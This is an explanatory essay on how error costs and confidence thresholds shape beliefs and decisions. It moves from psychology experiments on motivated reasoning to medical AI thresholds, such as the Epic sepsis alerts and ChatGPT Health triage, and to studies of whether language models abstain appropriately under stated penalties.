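James Friedrich in 1993, and Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman in 1996, developed the idea that much apparent bias comes from people trying to avoid serious mistakes. *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* (Lynch, 2022) sets out the version that philosophers have taken up. In this version, people have a "confidence threshold" for each belief, which is higher when being wrong would have worse consequences, much like an evidence threshold for acting. They also examine the evidence more critically in those cases, and they settle for less evidence when it is hard to collect.

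The theory explains unwelcome beliefs as well as comfortable ones. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a CIA officer called Gordon is suspected of being a double agent. His parents and his colleagues have roughly the same evidence, and neither group wants him to be guilty. But his colleagues could be in danger if they wrongly trusted him, so they need little evidence to conclude that he is guilty. His parents would risk their relationship with him by wrongly condemning him, so they need a lot. A theory that people simply believe what they want would fit the parents but not the colleagues.

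The theory also fits the experiments on accuracy goals, since people took more care when errors mattered more. It accounts less well for the distress that Gordon's parents would feel if they thought he was guilty. Mele counts this distress as a cost of falsely believing in his guilt, but Lynch objects that it is not an error cost because, like the restaurant owner's distress, it does not depend on the belief being false. The same objection applies to the saliva test if participants waited because they dreaded bad news. The memory experiments are even harder for the theory to explain, because it is difficult to say what serious mistake someone avoids by remembering introverted episodes more quickly.

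One response is to count more things as costs. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) models people as weighing the usefulness of a belief, which can include emotional comfort and acceptance by a group, against the effort of changing their minds. In simple simulations, the model reproduces confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes) and polarization. Because it counts comfort as a benefit, the model doesn't separate avoiding error from wishful thinking, though it may well describe people accurately, and the behavior may even be good for them.

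Lynch's main objection is that confidence thresholds probably govern what people accept, meaning what they take for granted when they act, rather than what they believe. He borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which someone planning a building project assumes that every contractor's bill will come in at the top of the estimated range. This is sensible because running out of money halfway through would be a disaster. But in a bet on who could guess the final cost most closely, the planner would give a lower figure. Similarly, Gordon's colleagues may keep secrets from him while thinking he is probably innocent.

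Lynch admits to having no argument that rules out a purely causal effect of feared costs on belief. *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt* (Fox, 2024) discusses an evolutionary version of the idea, in which natural selection gave people biases that reduce the cost of false alarms and misses. If a person really believes a stick is a snake because snakes are dangerous, error costs have affected the belief itself. That might have been useful for our ancestors, but an AI system that can report a probability and apply a separate threshold doesn't need it.

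### Why unequal responses do not reveal a motive

Political psychologists have often tried to detect directional goals by changing whether a conclusion suits the participant. In one common design, "outcome switching", everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but some participants read that it supports their side and others that it supports the other side. In another, "party cues", everyone reads about the same policy, but the politicians shown endorsing it differ between participants. Participants usually respond more favorably when the result or the endorsement suits them.

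Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that neither design can usually show that motivation caused the difference. The change in the materials would have to affect people's reasoning only through their political motivation, but it also changes other things, including how well the materials fit their prior beliefs. People can reasonably judge a source partly by whether its claims are plausible given those beliefs.

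Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a gun law reduced homicides, and that 70% of studies are sound. Sound studies always get the right answer, and unsound ones are right half the time. The reader should then be 79% confident that a study is sound if it reports that the law worked, but only 48% confident if it reports that the law failed. This gap of 31 percentage points would arise between studies with identical methods even if the reader had no preference about the answer. The reader may have originally reached the 80% figure by wishful thinking, but this experiment could not show that. Williams (2023) defends the older conclusion in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*.

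### A message that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed an experiment to remove the effect of prior beliefs. For one question, participants were given the US murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and estimated the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. They gave the median of their beliefs, the figure they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the answer was above or below that figure. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants rated the probability that it came from True News.

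If $\theta$ is the answer and $m$ is the participant's median, Bayes' rule gives the odds after a message that says "greater":

$$\frac{P(\text{True}\mid\text{greater})}{P(\text{Fake}\mid\text{greater})} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{Fake})}\times\frac{P(\theta>m)}{P(\theta<m)}.$$

The last fraction is 1 by the definition of a median, so the message should not affect trust in the source. The same is true of a "less" message. This holds however the participant arrived at the median, and whether or not they generally update too little.

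About 1,300 people in the United States completed the experiment online in 2018, and Thaler analyzed the 987 who passed checks on attention and comprehension. On nine political topics, participants thought messages favoring their own party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages favoring the other party. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the topics and was larger for stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the country, was between the two. Thaler got the same main results from a new sample a year later.

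Error costs can't easily explain the gap either, because Thaler asked for a probability and rewarded accuracy with a rule that treated both kinds of mistake alike. But the incentive was weak near the right answer, since someone who said 60% when they should have said 50% would lose only 1 point out of 100 on average.

Thaler also considered whether participants were just expressing loyalty to their party. Half of them had the chance to revise their first guess after seeing the message, and this group was more likely to follow messages that favored their party. If they had only wanted to express loyalty, they should have already done so in their first guesses.

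But the result depends heavily on the medians. Suppose participants thought True News and Fake News were equally likely, and really believed there was a 54.5% chance that the answer was on their party's side of the median they gave. Bayes' rule alone would then produce a gap of 9 points. Thaler acknowledges that errors in this direction could explain the results, for example if people gave a hasty first guess and then thought harder when they saw the message. Thaler found that participants spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it. I would be more convinced by a version of the experiment that gave people time to reconsider their median before they saw any message.

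### Changing the order of the evidence

Thaler's messages contain no information, unlike most evidence that people encounter. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use more realistic material and vary its order. Someone who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same final belief whichever of two pieces of information comes first. But if a preference affects how people read an argument, it should have more effect when they acquire the preference before reading.

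In their first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals. For each, they saw which party's politicians supported it and read a reason for or against it, in random order. As in older studies, participants rated reasons that fitted their existing view about 10 points higher out of 100, and endorsements from their own party strongly affected how they planned to vote. But the endorsements did not have a larger effect when participants saw them before the reason. The estimated effect was slightly smaller in that case, and the difference was not statistically significant.

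The second experiment left out the parties and assigned participants at random to argue for or against a proposal. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12% among participants who knew their side beforehand, which suggests that knowing their side affected how they took in the information. These participants' beliefs began to diverge while they were still reading, which accounts for about half of the increase.

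Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may do more than partisanship to produce motivated reasoning. This seems right for their two experiments, but the first could have missed a partisan effect that was already present. Participants tended to expect politicians from their own party to agree with them, so they may have had a preference before they saw any endorsement. An order effect can also occur without motivated reasoning, because people remember the first and last items in a list best. That is less of a worry in the second experiment, where the same change of order had an effect that it did not have in the first.

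### Which methods carry over to machines

Thaler's method would work for any numerical question put to an AI system. A developer could ask for the system's median forecast of next quarter's incidents at the factory, then say that a source of unknown reliability puts the figure higher or lower than that. If the system trusts "lower" more only when its instructions mention the operator's reputation, the instructions have probably distorted its judgment. The developer also has to run the test without those instructions, because a system that misstates its median would trust one answer more than the other even if it had no preference.

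Card-turning also has a close equivalent in an AI agent's file searches. A developer can use the agent's records to count how many files it opened before it stopped, and check whether it searches longer after unwelcome findings. As with the saliva test, the developer should also vary how common hazards are, to find out whether the extra searching makes sense.

Changing the order of information is a less conclusive test for a language model than for people. Little and Nunnari assume that people don't fully reconsider what they have read once they learn which side it helps. A language model can draw on everything in its instructions when it writes an answer, so a preference stated last could still affect how it uses the evidence. A difference between the two orders would be informative, but finding no difference would be weak evidence that the preference had no effect.

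Paying for accuracy does not carry over to language models, because Thaler could assume that participants wanted the $10 bonus and there is no reason to assume a model would. Telling a model that it will earn points for accuracy only adds another instruction, which can change the stated probabilities, as it did for Llama 4 Scout. Developers can reward accuracy during training, but this changes how the model behaves, so they would no longer be testing the model whose judgment they wanted to check.

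## Who sets the thresholds in systems now in use

Psychologists running an experiment can set the penalty for each mistake and tell the participants. In a hospital, mistakes have real consequences, but often nobody has written down how serious each one is, and a software company, a hospital committee, a doctor and a patient may each have influenced the threshold. Medicine is still a good field for studying these influences, because researchers can compare a system's outputs with what later happened to patients.

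### Thresholds that patients could set

Many programs that read medical images calculate the probability that a disease is present. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a commentary in which the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues ask what a program should do with that probability. It could apply a fixed threshold, often chosen by programmers, and show the doctor only a recommendation. It could show the doctor the probability itself, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report theirs. Or it could prompt for the patient's values and set the threshold to fit them.

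Suppose one patient thinks a missed breast cancer is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and another thinks it is 9 times as bad. Their thresholds for a biopsy are a 2% and a 10% chance of cancer. If both have an 8% chance, the first should have the biopsy and the second should not, but a program with a fixed threshold of 5% would recommend it to both. If both have a 3% chance, the program would recommend it to neither, even though the first patient would want it.

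Creel and colleagues compare six ways of organizing breast screening. In two of them, the program decides without a human reader, using either a fixed threshold or one fitted to the patient. In two others, a doctor also reads the scan, but neither the doctor nor the program uses the patient's view of how bad a missed cancer would be compared with a false alarm. Creel and colleagues recommend more research on the remaining two. In one, the doctor combines the program's probability with the patient's answers to a questionnaire. In the other, the program uses those answers to make a recommendation, which the doctor can overturn.

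In a survey of patient-advocacy groups in the United States, most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader. Most also worried that a doctor or a program would hide uncertainty about their scans, or would deal with it without considering their preferences.

The paper acknowledges that a questionnaire would be difficult to design. The wording of the questions can influence the answers, and many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, which means finding a disease that would never have harmed them. Someone who usually dislikes false alarms may feel differently about a particular scan, so the questionnaire needs a way to override earlier answers. Doctors may not want the extra work. Some patients will have no preference, so somebody still has to choose a sensible default threshold for them.

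People can also easily choose a threshold that matches nobody's values. Stanford HAI suggests that a program might use a threshold of 90% or more for a patient who badly wants to avoid treatment. By the threshold formula, that suits only a patient who considers a needless follow-up at least nine times as bad as a missed disease. A questionnaire should therefore have patients compare the two errors, and the software should calculate the threshold from their answers.

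Patients seem entitled to make this choice, since they suffer most of the harm from either error. That is less true of diagnoses such as tuberculosis, because a patient whose case is missed may infect other people, who also have an interest in where the threshold is.

### Values in clinical formulas and language models

Doctors have methods for measuring how bad patients consider an outcome. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes one called the standard gamble. The patient chooses between living with a condition for certain and a gamble that leads either to normal health or to death. Someone who would accept at most a 5% risk of death to escape the condition considers it one-twentieth as bad as dying. These interviews take a long time, so researchers often rely on averages from population surveys, which may not match a particular patient's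 values.

Yu and colleagues also show that values can affect an estimate as well as a threshold. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimates more accurate, but hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force recommended a new equation that leaves race out. The refitted equation can still be accurate on average, unlike an estimate lowered because someone prefers the result. It also affects every decision that uses the estimate, including drug doses, while a new transplant cutoff would affect only transplants.

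Language models add another difficulty, because a user can change whose values they apply. Yu and colleagues discuss a rather short 14-year-old boy whose growth hormone peaks at 8 on a test. That result is low in the United States, where the normal range starts at 10, but normal in many other countries, where it starts at 7. The researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, about treating him from the standpoint of his doctor, his insurance company and his parents. These parties can reasonably disagree about whether two extra centimeters of height are worth two years of daily injections, but they have no such reason to disagree about how many centimeters he is likely to gain. Someone who reads only the recommendation can't tell whether the instruction to take a party's standpoint changed the model's estimate of the gain or its judgment of whether the gain is worth the injections.

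Even without an instruction, the model makes a default recommendation, which depends on its training data and on the people who rated its answers during training. About 40 contractors rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. A patient who asks such a model for advice may get a recommendation based on a threshold that reflects the contractors' general preferences about answers, though none of them considered the patient's disease.

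### Costs that enter during training

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that judgments about how bad each kind of error is can shape a classifier during training. Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its settings until its total error on past examples is as small as possible. If they count one kind of error more heavily, they end up with different settings. Karaca gives the example of a bank predicting which customers will repay a loan. A bank that is keen to lend will give more weight to the error of rejecting a customer who would repay, while a cautious bank will give more weight to accepting one who would not, so the same records can produce two different classifiers.

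Giving both errors the same weight does not avoid the problem. If 1% of patients have cancer, a program that labels every patient healthy is right 99% of the time but misses every cancer.

Karaca's bank classifier only accepts or rejects applicants. But the same weighting also affects classifiers that report probabilities. Suppose engineers train one on factory logs with a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities (the logarithmic loss), and multiply the penalty by $C_M$ for logs from hazardous factories and by $C_{FA}$ for logs from safe ones. If the evidence makes a hazard $p$ likely, the classifier minimizes its penalty by reporting

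$$q = \frac{p\,C_M}{p\,C_M + (1-p)\,C_{FA}}.$$

If a missed danger costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, a classifier weighted by those costs will give 61% to a log that should get 15%. It would send the same alerts with a threshold of 50% as an unweighted classifier would with a threshold of 10%, but a regulator who reads 61% will think that the factory is probably dangerous. Engineers can also count the costs twice by applying the 10% threshold to the weighted figure. The system will then send an alert whenever the true probability is above about 1.2%.

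Anyone who knows the weights can undo their effect by dividing the reported odds by 9. Someone who doesn't know them can still notice the problem by checking calibration, since only about 15% of the logs with a reported figure of 61% will turn out to be hazardous. Dividing by 9 is less exact for a simple classifier that cannot fit all the data well. Weighting makes such a classifier concentrate on avoiding the more serious errors, which can be a good reason to use weights, but it also changes the patterns the classifier learns.

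Karaca concludes that social values are essential to building classifiers of this kind. That is too strong if engineers follow Elkan's advice and weigh the consequences of errors only after training. Karaca does allow that comparing a classifier's predictions with the labels on test data is free of social values. This seems right once the labels are settled, though the dioxin slides show that settling them can be the hard part.

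Some philosophers think that values enter machine learning at a deeper level. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson points out that past data never settle what to conclude about new cases, so engineers need further assumptions. Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate the scientific values behind these assumptions from social ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Values in Machine Learning*, objects that many of the assumptions are factual beliefs about the subject. For example, when Yann LeCun and colleagues built a program to read handwritten digits in 1989, they designed it on the assumption that a shape detector useful in one part of an image would probably be useful in other parts. Whether that is true of images doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

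Sterkenburg adds that if no scientific reason could ultimately justify such assumptions, social values could not justify them either. He still thinks practical choices are unavoidable. LeCun's team, for instance, could not train their program on a simple count of mistakes, so they had to choose from several other reasonable measures of error. Sterkenburg leaves the argument from inductive risk aside, so his criticism does not affect what Karaca says about the consequences of errors.

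Stakes can also determine how thoroughly people should check a model before they rely on it. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan compares two neural networks whose workings are hard to follow. One tells melanomas from harmless moles, and the other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer. The evidence linking faces to sexual orientation was much weaker, and people have used similar theories about faces to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan argues that accepting the second network's findings therefore requires more independent evidence and more insight into which features it uses.

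Like Ma and Valton's call for more tests before predicting cancer, this assumes that wrongly accepting a result is worse than wrongly rejecting it. Delaying use of the melanoma program also harms people, but Sullivan notes that it was accurate only on white skin, which is a good reason not to use it for everyone.

### A sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic, which makes medical records software, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis score and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021.

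Researchers testing the Epic Sepsis Model used a cutoff of 6, within the range Epic recommended, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model sent alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those who had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that about 12% of the model's alerts were correct.

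Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports. But a higher threshold would have missed even more patients. The main problem was that the score did not separate patients with sepsis from those without it well. A patient with sepsis scored higher than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The alert figures imply a $d'$ of about 0.5, compared with 2 for the original system in the signal detection example.

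Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, but considered its use of billing codes to identify cases imprecise.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and it did better than the first version in all four. For the comparison, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

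| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

These scores are the researchers' benchmark, and the hospitals may have used other cutoffs for their alerts. Still, they show how little we can infer about values from a cutoff. At these cutoffs, the average alert in Michigan is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, while in Oregon 2.8 times is enough. Wong and colleagues applied the same standard to both, so the difference doesn't show that missing sepsis matters more in Michigan.

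Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that each health system chooses its own cutoff. Epic recommended a cutoff of 25 for an initial evaluation. Epic's score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, so a hospital cannot set the cutoff just by working out how bad each kind of error is. It also has to find out how often its own patients with a given score develop sepsis.

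Tuttle and colleagues tested the unadjusted model on about 32,000 hospital stays in the Boston area. At a cutoff of 25, it found 62% of sepsis cases, with six false alerts for every true one, counting at most one alert per stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and when the researchers evaluated scores throughout the stay, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital might use the first figure if its main concern is unnecessary examinations, but the second is more relevant to how often nurses are interrupted. Under the second figure, a missed case has to be much worse to justify the same cutoff.

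Many hospitals also let staff mute the alerts for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the model performed hardly better than chance, probably because an early false alarm silenced later alerts that would have been correct. Whoever sets the muting period also decides which patients the system will miss, perhaps without thinking of it as a threshold.

Some misses are not caused by the threshold. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model cannot give reliable scores that early. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients, but hospitals still have to treat them.

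Alerts can also affect the data that researchers use to judge them. In both 2026 studies, a patient counts as a sepsis case only if a doctor has ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. Some patients may therefore count partly because an alert prompted those orders, and patients whom everyone overlooked may never count. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to the new model, which suggests this effect was small. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the model while it was hidden from staff.

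### Chatbots that advise patients

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public medical guidance, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, using 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

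It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, and more urgent care than needed in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home. A threshold that was too high would have caused the first kind of error but prevented the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect a bias towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are rare in the training data. Inconsistency could also contribute, since errors at either end of a four-point scale can only go towards the middle.

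The emergency figure is based on just two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses.

The chatbot's explanations give some hints about why it did not send these patients to hospital. In the asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but argued that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. It may have required near-certainty before sending anyone to hospital, or it may have underestimated the danger. In the diabetes case, it identified mild ketoacidosis but treated it as something a patient could manage outside hospital. That looks more like a mistake about the disease, which a lower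 threshold would not necessarily correct.

The researchers also included borderline cases in which doctors would accept either of two recommendations. When the choice was between an emergency department and a visit within two days, the chatbot chose the later visit 73% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider delay the more dangerous error, so a system that weighed the errors as they do would presumably favor the emergency department. But the result could also mean that the chatbot rated these patients as less ill than the doctors did.

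Telling the chatbot that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor changed its recommendation more often in borderline cases (13% of responses compared with 3%). The chatbot could have been responding reasonably to evidence, since relatives may have noticed something. But only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, so it wasn't simply adopting their opinion.

A result about suicidal thoughts is harder to defend. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old patient described such thoughts, but in none when the researchers added normal blood tests to the same description. Normal blood tests are not a reason to think someone is safe from suicide, and they don't make failing to help less serious.

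Comparing several chatbots on the same cases also gives some evidence about thresholds. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three on depression in older people.

| Topic | Chatbot | Advice not urgent enough | Advice too urgent |
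|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Depression | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Depression | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

The chatbots that missed more urgent cases were probably worse at judging how ill the patients were, not just less cautious. In both studies they also raised slightly more false alarms, whereas less caution alone should have led to fewer. The differences in false alarms were small enough to be due to chance.

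Error rates are also hard to compare across studies. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools gave advice that was not urgent enough in 2% to 17% of cases, but the study with the lowest figure may have counted only errors that could cause harm. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the British health service's online symptom checker arranged for a patient with a dangerous eye condition to speak to a nurse instead of sending the patient to an emergency department. The researchers counted this as an error, but it was also a form of abstention, and whether it was a bad one depends on how soon the nurse would have called.

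### What developers ask of their models

Chatbot developers rarely publish thresholds, but some publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a long one that it calls a constitution. OpenAI has published several versions of its Model Spec since 2024.

The constitution says Claude should be calibrated, and the 2025 versions of the Model Spec call for OpenAI's models to mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. The Model Spec also ranks a confident right answer to a factual question as best, a confident wrong one as worst, and not answering in between. This ranking is sensible, but it is compatible with almost any threshold for answering. If a wrong answer is a quarter as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer whenever it is at least 20% sure, whereas the ninefold penalty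 discussed earlier would require 90%.

The constitution addresses motivated distortion directly by asking Claude to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones, and ideally more strictly. Stricter checking is harmless if the model gives every check its proper weight, which the earlier system that dropped unwelcome alerts did not do. It may help if the model already tends to favor convenient conclusions. The Model Spec relies more on ruling out certain motives. It tells models not to flatter users, and not to adopt OpenAI's revenue or their own survival as goals.

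Both documents also call for more caution when mistakes would be more serious. Under the Model Spec, warnings about uncertainty should be clearer when a wrong answer could do real harm. The constitution comes closer to stating a threshold. It says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. By the threshold formula, refusing at one in a million makes sense if helping a malicious user is about a million times as bad as turning away an honest one.

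Neither document gives comparable figures for ordinary medical questions. Under the Model Spec, a model should be more careful about an asthma attack than about a sore throat, but it has to set its own threshold for how likely respiratory failure must be before it advises someone to go to hospital.

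## Experiments on whether language models adjust to error costs

A developer who lets a language model set its own threshold relies on it to require more evidence when mistakes are worse. Researchers can test this by telling the model how many points each outcome is worth and letting it decline to answer. A model that adjusts properly will abstain more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rises, while its confidence in any given answer stays the same.

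### Exam questions with stated penalties

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, from a broad academic test called MMLU, and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Refusing to answer always scored 0. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, answering was worthwhile only if the model was at least 89% sure. When a right answer earned 8 and a wrong one lost 1, the threshold was 11%, so even a random guess among the four options was worthwhile.

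In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best strategy was to refuse every question. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. They also made the opposite mistake, refusing some questions when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

The models could handle the payoffs when they had nothing else to work out. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 versions of a pure gamble, such as picking one of four boxes, with the same point values. When the models could only lose, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was in combining three skills: answering the question, judging how likely the answer was to be right, and weighing the points.

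Separating the skills into steps listed in a single prompt made little difference. Giving each step its own call to the model, and passing the result to the next, helped a great deal when errors were heavily penalized. Under the 8-point penalty, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA was −3.21 with the ordinary prompt, −3.29 with the list of steps and −0.05 with separate calls. The average for all six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31, but they would still have scored higher by refusing every question.

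Separate calls probably helped because the models were much more likely to write out the expected value of answering. Without that calculation, a model could be 95% confident and still decline because a loss of 8 seemed large, even though answering would gain 0.55 points on average. The confidence estimates were also more accurate when the second call contained only the chosen letter, without the reasoning behind it, and this improved the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. The method resembles Elkan's advice for classifiers, since the call that answered the question did not mention the points.

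Separate calls lowered scores when the penalty for errors was small. With 8 points for a right answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, the average GPQA score was 0.41 when the models weren't told the scoring and 0.36 with separate calls, because the models refused questions that were worth a guess. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the option to refuse in such cases. This works, but it means a person, rather than the model, adjusts to the small penalty.

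o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, had the same weakness. With the 8-point penalty, separate calls raised o3-mini's GPQA score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

### Steady confidence and almost no abstention

Wang and colleagues tested ten newer models in January 2026 with a framework called RiskEval. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. The models saw the penalty but not the confidence threshold it implied for answering, which is about 99% for a 100-point penalty. The questions came from school mathematics, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

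The models' stated confidence and accuracy stayed almost flat as the penalty for wrong answers rose. The working test requires this, because a higher penalty is not evidence about whether an answer is right. But the confidence threshold for answering should have risen, and it did not. The models kept answering nearly everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

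To measure how much this lowered scores, Wang and colleagues applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence and discarded the answers below it. The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by one plus the penalty, so a model that always abstains scores 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the right threshold |
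|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

All ten models gained between 0.313 and 0.685, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they had not used in their decisions. None reached 0, however, because they too often stated high confidence in wrong answers. GPT-5-nano came closest, probably because it rarely stated confidence near 100%. On GPQA, which was easier for the models, the gains were much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.16 when averaged over all penalties.

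### A threshold inside the model

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Their four-phase experiment tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In Phase 1, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers measured their confidence in two ways. They took the probability each model gave its chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-step verbal scale. The models could not yet abstain, so neither measure could reflect a decision to abstain.

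Phase 2 added a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% on all questions in Phase 1. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted which questions it abstained on, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, question wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points, so the shift from abstaining to answering was gradual.

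A threshold of 77% would be right if a wrong answer lost 3.3 times as much as a right one gained, but Kumaran and colleagues did not specify any gains or losses. They told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry, and that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The 77% threshold could reflect the advice to be safe, which is a reason to raise the threshold, or the warning about missing answers, which is a reason to be less sure of every option.

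### Steering the model's confidence

Phase 3 tested whether confidence causes abstention or only accompanies it. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference to the activations while Gemma reads a new question should raise its confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it.

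This technique, called activation steering, greatly changed how often Gemma abstained on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28% of them without steering, on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 54% with the strongest push towards high confidence, as one would expect when a model answers questions it would otherwise have skipped.

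Steering could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing how much confidence it required. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these with a mediation analysis, which divides a total effect among the routes by which it might have come about. If $X$ is the strength of the steering, $M_1$ the change in confidence and $M_2$ the change in the chance of abstaining at a given level of confidence, the model is

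$$M_1 = a_1X, \qquad M_2 = a_2X, \qquad \ln\frac{\Pr(\text{abstain})}{1-\Pr(\text{abstain})} = c'X + b_1M_1 + b_2M_2,$$

leaving out constants and random error. The effect through confidence is $a_1b_1$, and the effect through the policy is $a_2b_2$. These came to −0.55 and −0.22, compared with a total effect of −0.82, so the researchers attribute 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to policy. The figures are best read as relative sizes. There was also a direct effect of −0.32, and the three add up to more than the total because the equation for abstention is not linear.

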